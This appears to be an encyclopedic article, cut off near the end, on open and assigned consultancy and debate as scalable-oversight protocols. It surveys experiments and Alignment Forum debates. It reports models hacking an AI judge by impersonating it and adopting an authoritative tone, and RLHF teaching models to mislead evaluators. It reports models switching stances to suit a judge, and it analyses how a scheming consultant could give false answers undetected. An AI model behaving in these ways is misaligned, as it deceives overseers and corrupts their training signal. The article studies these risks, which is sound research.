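# Open consultancy and open debate: oversight protocols in which the model chooses the answer it defends

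## Consultancy and debate with assigned or chosen answers

Open consultancy and open debate are procedures for supervising an AI model that knows more than its overseer. In both, a strong model chooses an answer to a question and argues for it, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides whether to believe the argument. They are variants of consultancy and debate, in which the experimenter usually assigns the model an answer to defend, whether true or false. All four belong to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems.

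People already ask AI models questions they could not settle themselves, and then have to rely mostly on the model's own explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this situation to consultancy, because one model gives one answer and a person must decide whether to accept it.

The judge's verdict is often also used as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fine-tuning language models, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are. So when a judge falls for a bad argument, the damage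 goes beyond one wrong answer, because the reward makes similar arguments more likely.

### Four protocols and one question

Suppose the strong model can read the full text of a science-fiction story that the judge cannot see, which is how several of the experiments below create their gap in knowledge. The question is whether the captain turns the ship around because the fuel is running out or because the crew is about to mutiny. The fuel answer is true, but a model that has to defend the mutiny answer can cite a scene in which two crew members complain about the captain.

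In assigned consultancy, the experimenter flips a coin to choose which of two answers the model will defend. Suppose the coin picks the mutiny. The model, as consultant, writes a short speech arguing for that answer and supports it with passages from the story, which the software marks as genuine quotations. The judge sees the question, both answers, the speech and the quoted passages. She can ask questions, such as whether anybody actually refused an order, and the consultant replies. After a few rounds she decides. If the protocol is used for training, the consultant's reward is the probability the judge finally assigns to the mutiny, or simply whether she picked it. Because a coin chose the side, the mere fact that the consultant is defending the mutiny is no evidence that it is the correct answer.

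In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend instead of having one assigned at random. The speeches, quotations and reward stay the same, but the reward now influences the choice of answer too. The model receives the same reward for convincing the judge of either answer, so training will favour whichever one convinces her more often. The hope is that this is usually the true one. The model's choice also gives the judge information, because the model has read the story, and she has to decide how much weight to give that choice.

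Debate adds a second strong model, often a copy of the first. A coin flip decides which debater defends the fuel answer and which defends the mutiny answer. Both write opening statements, then respond to each other's, and the judge reads the whole exchange before she decides. When the mutiny debater quotes the two crew members who complained, the fuel debater can quote the engineer's report and point out that both crew members obeyed the next order. In consultancy, the judge would have had to think of asking about that herself. Each debater's reward depends on how far it convinces the judge of its answer, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

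In open debate, one of the two models, the protagonist, picks its answer, and the other, the antagonist, has to defend the opposite one. The antagonist therefore defends the wrong answer whenever the protagonist picks the correct one, even if it would have picked the correct answer itself, and defends the correct answer when the protagonist picks the wrong one. The judge reads the same kind of transcript as in an ordinary debate and could not tell from the format alone which debater had chosen. Unlike in an ordinary debate, the experimenter can measure how often the judge sides with the answer the model picked, and in training, the reward for winning would affect which answer the model picks as well as how it argues.

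### How debaters lost the choice of answer

The original proposal for debate as a safety method let the agents choose their answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, describes a game in which two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. The two answers may be the same. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which puts Bob ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

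In a section headed "No one is forced to lie", the paper presents the free choice of answer as an advantage. No agent's job is to fool the human, and the designers avoid deliberately training a model to deceive. They hope for an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This depends on a claim they call empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

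*AI safety via debate* argues for a second speaker by analogy with complexity theory. Suppose the judge is a fast program $H$ that outputs true or false. Alone, $H$ can settle only the questions it can compute itself. If one agent supplies supporting material $x$, as in consultancy, $H$ can settle questions of the form "is there an $x$ that $H$ accepts?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with $y$, the question becomes whether there is an $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever $y$ the opponent gives. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

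One example from Irving and colleagues is counting the primes below a huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is false, at least one half has a false count, so Bob names that half and Alice has to split it again, until they are arguing over a single number that a program can test. Alice's best play is therefore to state the true total at the start. This is structured like an open debate, since Alice picks the answer and Bob can only attack it. Irving and colleagues say they don't expect real training to get anywhere near the theoretical limit.

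The first experiment, in the same paper, introduced assigned answers. Language models were too weak for a real debate in 2018, so the experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two game-playing programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small classifier, saw only the few pixels that the players revealed in turn. The experimenters assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so an agent trained to optimal play would end up honest without being assigned to be. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and the honest player won on 88.9% of them when the players chose the six pixels in debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

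These results come from games in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it did not have to commit, and won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Much of the honest player's success therefore depended on the liar committing to an answer before the debate. All four protocols above require this commitment, whoever chooses the answer.

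Irving and colleagues proposed an experiment in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and recommended assigning the sides at random. If the debaters chose their own sides, both might tell the truth, and the experiment would provide no evidence about debaters who lie.

Theorists at first continued to let debaters choose their answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal treatment, defines a debate game as one in which two systems generate their own answers and then each argues that its answer is better. Most experimenters instead assigned the answers. Michael and colleagues at New York University, who ran debates on reading-comprehension questions in 2023, listed this first among the differences between their design and the 2018 one. Assigning the answers guaranteed that one debater defended the true answer and the other a false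 one, which the researchers needed to test whether a judge could tell them apart.

They also needed something to compare debate with, and consultancy was their invention for that purpose: one expert, and a 50% chance that the expert is defending the false answer. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The team used hard ones, about public-domain science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, and the judges never saw the stories except in quotations. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. In some sessions GPT-4 took the expert's part. The team scored the judges by the formula

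$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the true answer and $t$ the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who flips a coin at the beginning scores $-1$.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reused the dataset, the hidden story and the consultancy baseline, but used language models as the experts throughout. They ran both debates and consultancies for three rounds and capped every transcript at 900 words so that neither protocol gave the judge more to read. They ran each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant defending the true answer and once the false one, and averaged the results. For the headline results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments at each turn, and a second model without access to the story chose the one it rated most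 persuasive.

| Experiment | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people argue, people judge | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 argues, people judge | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, a language model judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, people judge | 88% | 78% | 60% |

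The figures are judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final answer was correct. They come from models that have long been surpassed, and they matter here mainly because they shaped the later argument.

Debate wins three of the four comparisons. The exception is fairly clearly due to GPT-4 being bad at lying. When it defended a false answer in consultancy, judges got the question right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the true one. Human consultants defending false answers deceived their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 lied badly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. Debate between people was the only condition in which the judges' average score, at $-0.89$, beat a coin flip.

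As Khan and colleagues selected harder for persuasive arguments, judge accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. The fall is partly due to the design, in which the consultant argues for the true and false answers equally often. If the consultant is so persuasive that the judge always agrees, the judge is right whenever the consultant defends the true answer and wrong whenever it defends the false one, so accuracy is exactly 50%. This is weak evidence about a consultant that chooses its own answer, because a judge who always agrees with that consultant is right as often as the consultant is.

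Assigning the answer is still the usual practice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing views judged claims about COVID-19, and the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer to make the comparison with debate fair. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative alternative, but it too treats debate between fixed, opposing positions as the field's predominant protocol, and therefore as the one to improve on.

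### Roger's proposal

In *Open consultancy*, a March 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, Fabien Roger proposed letting the model choose which answer to defend instead of assigning one (Roger, 2024). The proposal concerned models that might be scheming, meaning that they behave well in training while working against the people who train them. Roger thought that even these models could safely be given the choice, provided that training rewards them for being as convincing as possible.

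In his training procedure, the model picks a side and writes a justification for it. The non-expert judge sees both and estimates the probability that the side is correct, and that probability is the model's reward. The version with assigned answers is the same except that the side is chosen at random.

The larger difference comes after training. In assigned consultancy, the model is again given a random side of each new question and writes a justification, and the judge's verdict is the answer. In Roger's open consultancy, the user asks the trained model which side it would pick if it had to justify it, and takes that pick as the answer. The model need not write a justification, and there is no judge at this stage, though her probabilities during training shaped what the model learned to pick. In the ship example, a user asks why the captain turned around, the model answers that the fuel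 was running out, and the user accepts that answer.

Irving and colleagues had already made a similar point about their debate game. They said that once training is over, it is enough to stop after the agents have stated their answers, without running the debate. In both cases, the arguments serve to produce a reward during training, and people can then use the trained model's answers without them.

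Roger also described a variant called CoT-before open consultancy, in which the model reasons openly about which answer is correct before choosing a side. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer. Reasoning this way is risky for an assigned consultant. If it is told to defend "true" for a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle, and it works through the calculation in front of the judge, it will prove the statement false about half the time. A consultant that is free to choose can calculate first and defend the result, and a judge may reasonably take reasoning that does not seem aimed at a particular answer as a sign of good faith. Roger expected the variant to matter only for models that benefit from such reasoning.

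If the judge learns from experience that a trained open consultant is nearly always right, she will give its answers a high probability whatever it writes. The reward then stops varying, so it can't train the consultant further. Roger proposes that during training the judge score each justification as if a coin flip had picked the side, ignoring that the model chose it. If the judge is itself a model that needs training, he would train it on assigned consultancy, using questions with known answers, so the open protocol would still depend on the assigned one.

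In the first reply to the post, Michael thought that none of this was special to consultancy. Debate training would also reward a model for its choice of answer, so the model would learn to pick the answer most likely to win and defend it against the runner-up. He thought open consultancy should be compared with this "open" debate. He added that he, at least, had meant assigned consultancy as a baseline, not as a way of getting answers in practice, and that the even odds were there to make the judges' accuracies comparable.

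### The model's choice and the judge's verdict

The first large experiment with both open protocols came a few months later from Google DeepMind. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) adopted Roger's term and added open debate, with the protagonist and antagonist described above. Their open consultancy differs slightly from Roger's. They did no training. They asked the strong model each question directly and, from the consultancies they had already run, kept those in which the assigned answer matched the model's answer. For open debate, they labelled as protagonist the debater defending the answer the model gave when asked directly. They counted a question as correct if the judge chose the true answer, whatever the model had picked.

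Roger raised this in the comments under *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the Alignment Forum post on the study. He wrote that he had suggested simply trusting the consultant once it was trained, but accepted that taking the judge's answer was also reasonable. One of the study's authors replied that they took the judge's answer on purpose, because they cared about the kind of feedback a consultant would receive in training. The author added that the consultant's own accuracy would be a better measure of how well it answered questions.

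The two ways of scoring can come apart a long way, and some arithmetic shows where. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the model picks the true answer. Let $h$ be the chance that the judge accepts a true answer when the model defends it, and $d$ the chance that she accepts a false one. Someone who trusts the model's choice is right with frequency $a$. Someone who trusts the judge's verdict is right with frequency

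$$a\,h + (1-a)(1-d).$$

The judge's verdict is more accurate than the model's choice only when $(1-a)(1-d) > a(1-h)$, that is, when she rejects more false answers than true ones.

The human consultancies of 2023 give plausible values for $d$ and $h$. Judges there accepted a false answer 40% of the time, so $d = 0.4$, and their overall accuracy of 74% implies that $h$ was about 0.88. If an equally persuasive consultant chooses its own side, and chooses the true one on 90% of questions, the judge's verdict is right about 85% of the time. That is eleven points better than under assignment, but five points worse than accepting the model's answer without a judge. With these values, the judge improves on the model only if the model chooses the truth less than about 83% of the time. The rates would surely shift in a real open consultancy, because a judge who knows that the consultant chose its side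 has a reason to agree with it more often. If she always agrees, her accuracy is $a$, and a high score for the protocol doesn't measure her judgment.

Which number matters depends on the protocol's purpose. In the same comment thread, Roger described open consultancy as a way of extracting a model's beliefs, and said that he had never thought of it as a way to catch the model's mistakes. For that purpose, the trained model's pick matters, and it doesn't matter if the judge wrongly rejects some correct picks. Someone using an untrained or untrusted model today can rely only on the judge's verdict. For training, $h$ and $d$ matter on each question, because the reward favours picking the false answer wherever the judge would accept it more readily than the true one, however high $a$ was to begin with.

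## Why a model rewarded for persuading might choose the true answer

The model gets the same reward for convincing the judge whether its answer is true or false, so any incentive to choose the true answer has to come from the judge, who doesn't know which answer is true. Roger argues in *Open consultancy* that the judge can still provide this incentive if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. A model trained to be as convincing as possible then does best by arguing for the true answer, even if it would prefer people to believe something else.

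### The condition on convincingness

For a given question, let $c_c$ be the convincingness of the correct answer and $c_i$ that of the incorrect one, each measured by the best argument the model can make for it. Roger assumes that the model has access to both numbers. In the ship example, suppose the judge would give the fuel answer a probability of 0.8 after reading the best case for it, and the mutiny answer 0.6 after reading the best case for that. The consultant receives a reward of 0.8 for defending the fuel answer and 0.6 for defending the mutiny, so a fully trained consultant defends the fuel answer. In general, it picks the correct answer exactly when $c_c > c_i$. This condition can hold even when the judge would believe the incorrect answer after hearing only the case for it, as she would here with the mutiny.

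In assigned consultancy the coin picks each side half the time, and the judge's verdict is the answer. If she accepts an answer with a probability equal to her belief in it, she is right with frequency

$$\tfrac12\,c_c + \tfrac12\,(1-c_i) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(c_c - c_i),$$

which beats a coin toss exactly when $c_c > c_i$. With the ship's numbers it comes to 60%. Roger adds in a footnote that a judge who knew how convincing correct answers usually are could do better. She would accept at 0.8, reject at 0.6, and be right every time. A judge who accepts anything above 0.5 would accept both answers and be right half the time.

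So both protocols need the same inequality, but they make different use of it:

| Convincingness | Open consultancy (the model's pick is the answer) | Assigned consultancy (the judge's verdict is the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| $c_c = 0.8$, $c_i = 0.6$ | right 100% of the time | right 60% of the time |
| $c_c = 0.7$, $c_i = 0.7$ | anywhere from 0% to 100%, as the model prefers | right 50% of the time |
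| $c_c = 0.6$, $c_i = 0.8$ | right 0% of the time | right 40% of the time |

The accuracy of assigned consultancy depends on how much more convincing one answer is than the other, while the accuracy of open consultancy depends only on which answer is more convincing. Suppose the truth is more convincing by 0.1 on nine questions out of ten and less convincing by 0.1 on the tenth. Assigned consultancy then gets 54% of the questions right and open consultancy gets 90%. However, open consultancy gets the tenth question wrong every time, while assigned consultancy gets it right 45% of the time.

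The tie matters most if the model is scheming, because when $c_c = c_i$ a model that wants to mislead can pick the false answer without losing reward. Roger responds that nobody should consult an AI on such a question, since a coin toss does as well as assigned consultancy when the two are equal, and better when $c_c$ is lower. That is true, but the overseer has to know which questions these are, and the judge cannot identify them from one side of the argument. A probability of 0.7 looks the same to her whether the other answer would have reached 0.6 or 0.8. She could find out by hearing the best case for both sides on questions of the same kind whose answers she already knows. Roger's post originally claimed that open consultancy is always a more effective way of getting answers than assigned consultancy, but "always" is now struck out and replaced with "usually".

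Both acceptance rates also change during training, since training improves the model's arguments for false answers as well as true ones. Roger was somewhat reassured by the study by Khan and colleagues, in which a judge hearing one side believed true answers much more often than false ones, even after the researchers had selected hard for persuasive arguments. The gap between the two rates did narrow as they selected harder, but Roger expected it to widen if measured in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which he considers the natural scale for the reward. Suppose acceptance rises from 80% for true answers and 60% for false ones to 99% and 96%. The gap falls from 20 points to 3, but in log odds it grows from 0.98 to 1.42. The true answer remains the better choice on either scale, but the scale affects how strongly training favors it. The training procedure in Roger's post rewards the consultant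 in plain probability, so in this example it would barely favor the true answer by the end.

There is some evidence that training on approval raises $c_i$. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on true correctness, in question answering and programming. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much more under the imperfect reward, and Wen and colleagues concluded that this training teaches a model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when it is wrong. The result shows that a gap measured before training may not persist afterwards, but it doesn't show that falsehoods became more persuasive than truths, which would break Roger's condition.

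### A consultant that cannot foresee the judge's mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the consultant knows exactly what the judge will believe. Roger thinks open consultancy does even better when the consultant doesn't know this exactly, and that it can then beat debate. He supports this with three toy models.

In the first, the judge's reactions are mostly noise. The convincingness of the correct answer on a given question is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $+\epsilon$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that of the incorrect answer is a draw from one with mean $-\epsilon$ and the same spread, where $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $\sigma$. The scores can be negative, so it is easiest to read them as log odds. Let $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$. A debate comes out right when the correct answer's draw is the higher one. The difference between the draws has mean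 0.2 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so this happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.56,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Debate is right about 56% of the time. The open consultant has to choose before it knows either draw. It expects $+0.1$ from the true answer and $-0.1$ from the false one, so it always chooses the true one, and anyone who takes its pick as the answer is right 100% of the time.

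The result can be this good because nobody asks the judge for a verdict after training. If she ruled on the consultant's true answers and accepted those with a positive score, she would accept only 54% of them. Training averages her noisy reactions over thousands of questions, and the average reflects a small advantage for true answers that a single verdict mostly misses.

Roger's model relies on three assumptions, which he calls somewhat unrealistic. One is that the consultant can't predict the noise. If it could predict all of it, it would pick whichever answer was more convincing and would be right 56% of the time, the same as debate. A consultant that can predict even 1% of the variance in the noise picks the true answer only about 92% of the time, and one that can predict 10% picks it about 67% of the time. Roger expected AI models of the size used in 2024 to be poor, without practice,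 at guessing when the wrong answer would be easier to argue. But reinforcement learning against a judge gives them that practice.

The noise must also be independent between the two answers. If it affected both equally, as it would if the judge were in a credulous mood, it would cancel out when she compared them, and debate would be right every time. Finally, putting the two arguments side by side must not change how convincing either one is. Debate's supporters would be least likely to accept this assumption, because debate is designed to change how convincing the arguments are.

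The second toy model replaces the noise with a weakness that the consultant doesn't know about. The questions are like those in QuALITY, but the judge reads only Spanish, and only a small share of the texts are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation supporting the correct side makes her certain of it, and any other quotation leaves her at 50%. If 5% of the texts are in Spanish, debate gets those questions right and half of the rest, for an average accuracy of 52.5%. To the consultant, the judge seems to recognize the correct answer occasionally and at random. Defending the truth earns it 0.525 on average and defending a falsehood earns at most 0.5, so it always defends the truth, even on texts the judge can't read.

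In this example, the consultant's incentive to choose the true answer depends on its not knowing which texts affect its reward. After enough training, a capable model might well notice that its reward is always 0.5 unless the text is in Spanish. On the other 95% of texts, it would then expect the same reward for either answer, and a scheming consultant could answer all of them falsely without losing any reward. Debate would still be right 52.5% of the time, while the open consultant would be right only on the 5% of texts in Spanish.

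The third toy model concerns a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle, where a consultant gains from reasoning openly before it commits to a side. Suppose the judge believes a finished calculation with probability 0.95, and a clever argument written backwards from its conclusion with probability 0.6. If a debater or assigned consultant calculates in front of the judge, the result supports its side only half the time, so it earns $\tfrac12(0.95) + \tfrac12(0.05) = 0.5$ on average. It does better to skip the calculation and write the clever argument. An open consultant can calculate, defend whatever answer comes out, and earn 0.95.

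This works only if the model can't guess the result beforehand or work it out in private. Many current models reason at length in a hidden scratchpad before they write anything the judge sees. They can do the calculation there and show the judge only the parts that help their side. Roger expected the advantage to be greatest for models without a hidden scratchpad.

### Khan's objection

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 debate study, disagreed with Roger's post in a reply. His main objection is that $c_c$ and $c_i$ look like fixed properties of the two answers, when the convincingness of an argument depends on who reads it and what else she reads. The same argument for the true answer might have convincingness $c_c$ when a lone consultant makes it and a different value, $d_c$, when a debater does. In a debate the judge divides her belief between the two answers, so $d_c + d_i = 1$. In consultancy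 she hears only one side, so she could give 0.9 to either answer, depending on which one she heard about.

His example is the square root of 3. He says he could write plausible arguments both that it is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge in consultancy would accept whichever one she was shown. A judge who sees both can compare them and can accept only one. A false proof must contain a bad step, and in a debate the opponent has a reason to find it and point it out. So on the same question, consultancy might give $c_c = c_i = 0.9$, a tie, while debate gives $d_c = 0.9$ and $d_i = 0.1$. On this view, the claim that truth is easier to argue for may hold in debate but "has no grounding in consultancy".

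This also undermines the first toy model, which assumes that side-by-side presentation changes nothing. Khan thinks much of debate's value comes from the interaction between two experts, especially on questions that require criticizing an answer, not just choosing between answers. He expects the problem to be worst in scalable oversight, where the judge knows less than the model. AI control studies how to get useful work safely out of models that may be scheming. In that field the difficulty is more often a limited budget for checking, and there he considers open consultancy the better baseline.

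Roger then says that both kinds of consultancy will work where $c_c > c_i$. In the other regime, he says, assigned consultancy "certainly trumps" open consultancy because a scheming model will take every chance to sabotage the answer. His comment describes this second regime as the one "where c_i < c_c", which is the same inequality as the first. He seems to have reversed it, since his claim makes sense only if false answers are more convincing. On that reading, he is right that assigned consultancy wins, by 40% to 0% with the numbers in the table above. He is also right that a coin toss would beat both.

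Khan's point about dependence on the protocol is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether lone consultants argue equally well for both sides. In the human consultancies of 2023, judges accepted true answers about twice as often as false ones, so the truth had a large advantage on average even without an opponent. True and false answers may still have done equally well on many questions, though, and results from undergraduates arguing about short stories may not apply well to a trained model arguing about mathematics.

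Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, particularly those that gain little from reasoning openly, because the interaction between arguments is often important. He thought it was unclear when this starts to matter and for which tasks, and called it an empirical question. He also said he might have overstated how much better open consultancy is than assigned consultancy, but he still expected that overseers could identify the kinds of question on which they have no signal.

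### What debate training would teach

Michael points out that debate training would also reward a model for its choice of answer, which is relevant to Khan's objection. In Khan's notation, a debate-trained model picks the true answer whenever $d_c > d_i$. This inequality may hold for questions like the square root of 3 even if $c_c = c_i$.

The first toy model compares a trained consultant's choice of answer with the verdict at the end of a single debate. Michael's point removes most of the consultant's advantage, because a model trained by debate averages over the judge's noise in the same way. If it can't predict the noise either, it too will always choose the true answer. Roger agreed that debate used as a reward signal brings the benefits of open consultancy, and wrote that he hadn't really considered using it that way.

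Michael also expected a practical problem with the open versions. Once a model is right most of the time, the judge may stop paying attention and defer to it too early. One remedy would be to concentrate supervision on the kinds of question the model still gets wrong, which would bring its chance of being right back towards even. He could also imagine consultancy catching up with debate over the course of training, which experiments with answers fixed in advance would not show.

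Michael and Roger disagreed a little about whether reasoning before answering matters to the choice between consultancy and debate. Michael thought it didn't, because a debater can also produce many chains of reasoning and see which answers they lead to. Roger replied that this is a good way to find an argument for the correct side but can be a terrible way to find one for the incorrect side, since honest reasoning may almost never reach the wrong answer. The debater on the wrong side would have to start from its conclusion and work backwards to a case, so the judge would be comparing two quite different kinds of text.

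Roger's post had already proposed two ways of combining the protocols. In distilled debate, a model learns to predict how a debate on the question would end, and its prediction is used as the answer without running the debate. This smooths out the judge's noise and keeps debate's main strength, which is that each side can expose the other's mistakes. But it loses the benefit of open reasoning, and people can no longer read a debate that explains the decision. Michael's account of debate training leads to nearly the same protocol. The other proposal adds a participant trained by open consultancy to an ordinary debate. The judge reads its open reasoning alongside the debaters' speeches, and the debaters can argue about it. A non-expert still makes the final decision, which keeps it legible but brings back the judge's noise. Roger also expected the debaters' arguments about the consultant's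 reasoning to be less truth-seeking than their usual ones. He suspected that on some tasks the consultant's reasoning would be much stronger evidence than anything the debaters said, so it would be odd to call the result a debate.

### Roger's predictions and the nearest test

Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning and avoided tricks that make the judge's habits easier to learn from little data. He estimated a 50% chance that the version with open reasoning would beat both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a judge that is less capable than the expert or has fewer resources.

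No published experiment seems to have tested either prediction. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on QuALITY in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but they assigned the answers, half of them false, so the debaters could not learn which answer to choose. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used open consultancy as their main baseline, on code and logic puzzles, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but they did not train any models.

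The closest test is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. In the baseline, a single model solved a problem and wrote up its solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This amounts to open consultancy, except that the model could give any answer rather than choosing between two. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique and was rewarded with the share of votes the first copy lost. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not in training.

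The lone model at first behaved as Roger's argument predicts. Its accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6%, although its only reward was the judge's opinion. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or the critic, to write in an authoritative tone, and to declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. In Roger's terms, $c_c$ exceeded $c_i$ on enough questions early in training, and the model then found arguments that closed the gap.

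One finding bears directly on the first toy model. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a language model makes much the same exploitable mistakes from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, the judge's errors are more systematic than random, and a consultant that trains against the judge for long enough will learn to predict them.

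With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The gain at the peak is small. The researchers estimate that debate's peak was almost certainly the higher one, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy held up afterwards, since without true answers nobody would know when to stop training. Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic learned to fool the judge and accuracy collapsed. In a summary of the paper under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every lone-model setup they tried ended with the model hacking the judge. They also say that in practice they would keep only the first model's answer and discard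 the critique, which is close to what Michael described in 2024.

This is some evidence against Roger's first prediction, but it isn't decisive. The judge could check the mathematics herself, the model had a hidden scratchpad, and there was no hidden story to quote from. Training also ran long enough for the model to learn the judge's weaknesses thoroughly, whereas Roger's prediction was about a consultant that had not been given shortcuts to those weaknesses.

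Another experiment in the same paper supports his claim that the reward can override what a model would otherwise do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed the model in its prompt to give a wrong final answer. Early in training it obeyed, sometimes even writing in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction, solved the problems, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing her private reasoning and limiting her to fifty words, the lone model also learned to ignore the instruction, but then learned to hack her. The researchers call this a relatively mild stress test, since they had only asked the model to be wrong, and a model that had learned its own reasons to mislead might not give them up so easily.

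## What models choose to defend in experiments

The way an experimenter lets a model choose its answer affects whether it defends the one it believes or the one it expects the judge to accept. In Google DeepMind's 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues treated a model's direct answer to a question as its choice. The models chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. But the prompt asked only the question, without mentioning a judge, so the models had no reason to choose an answer to suit one.

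### Asking a model which side it wants

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told the model the purpose of its choice. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer: 200 moral scenarios with two possible actions, 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, the model is a personal trainer whose client asks about its certifications, and it must say whether it would claim more certifications than it has.

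Before any debate, the researchers asked each model every question five times, requiring a clear stance in at most fifty words, and took its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and asked again. If any of the four models answered a reworded question differently, they discarded that question for all four, leaving 145. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded.

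The models answered very consistently. Carro and colleagues measured this with an entropy score that is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and about 1.10 when it splits its replies evenly between the two stances and a refusal. The average scores ranged from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3. These scores show that the models' answers to the 145 questions are hard to shift by rewording, but not necessarily that the models believe those answers. A model with one stock reply to questions about deceiving clients would also score as consistent, and Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak.

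For each of these questions, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In their example, the model had put doing one's duty above retribution, so they made the judge a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice. In the prompt, they told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win the game, described the judge, and asked which of the two stances it chose to defend. They also asked the question without the description. They did this for both consultancy and debate.

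All four models frequently dropped their earlier stance and took the judge's side when given the description, but rarely did so without it. The difference is significant in both consultancy and debate ($p < 0.0001$ on McNemar's test, which compares paired outcomes on the same questions). With the description, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as lone consultants than as debaters, while the two OpenAI models switched more often as debaters. Without it, only GPT-4o switched at different rates in the two settings, slightly more often in debate.

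This is roughly what we would expect from the convincingness argument. A consultant that knows nothing about the judge has no reason to argue against its own view, but one that knows which way she leans can do better by defending the answer she favors. The models did this without training, given only a description in the prompt. The result is limited because these questions have no correct answer. A model that switches sides is not defending a falsehood, and it may not consider it dishonest to argue for vigilante justice in something called a game. The same models might behave differently if the judge had a false belief about a matter of fact, such as the boiling point of water.

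### Winning with and against belief

Carro and colleagues then ran the debates and consultancies with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. They told it to be analytical and objective, not to play the vindictive person or any of the other judges described to the models. The models chose their sides and wrote their arguments for the described judges, so the experiment can't show whether siding with those judges would have helped persuade them.

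It can show how models did when they argued with their earlier stance and against it. In the simultaneous debates, both models wrote at the same time and each pair argued every question both ways round. Carro and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, where the chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}},$$

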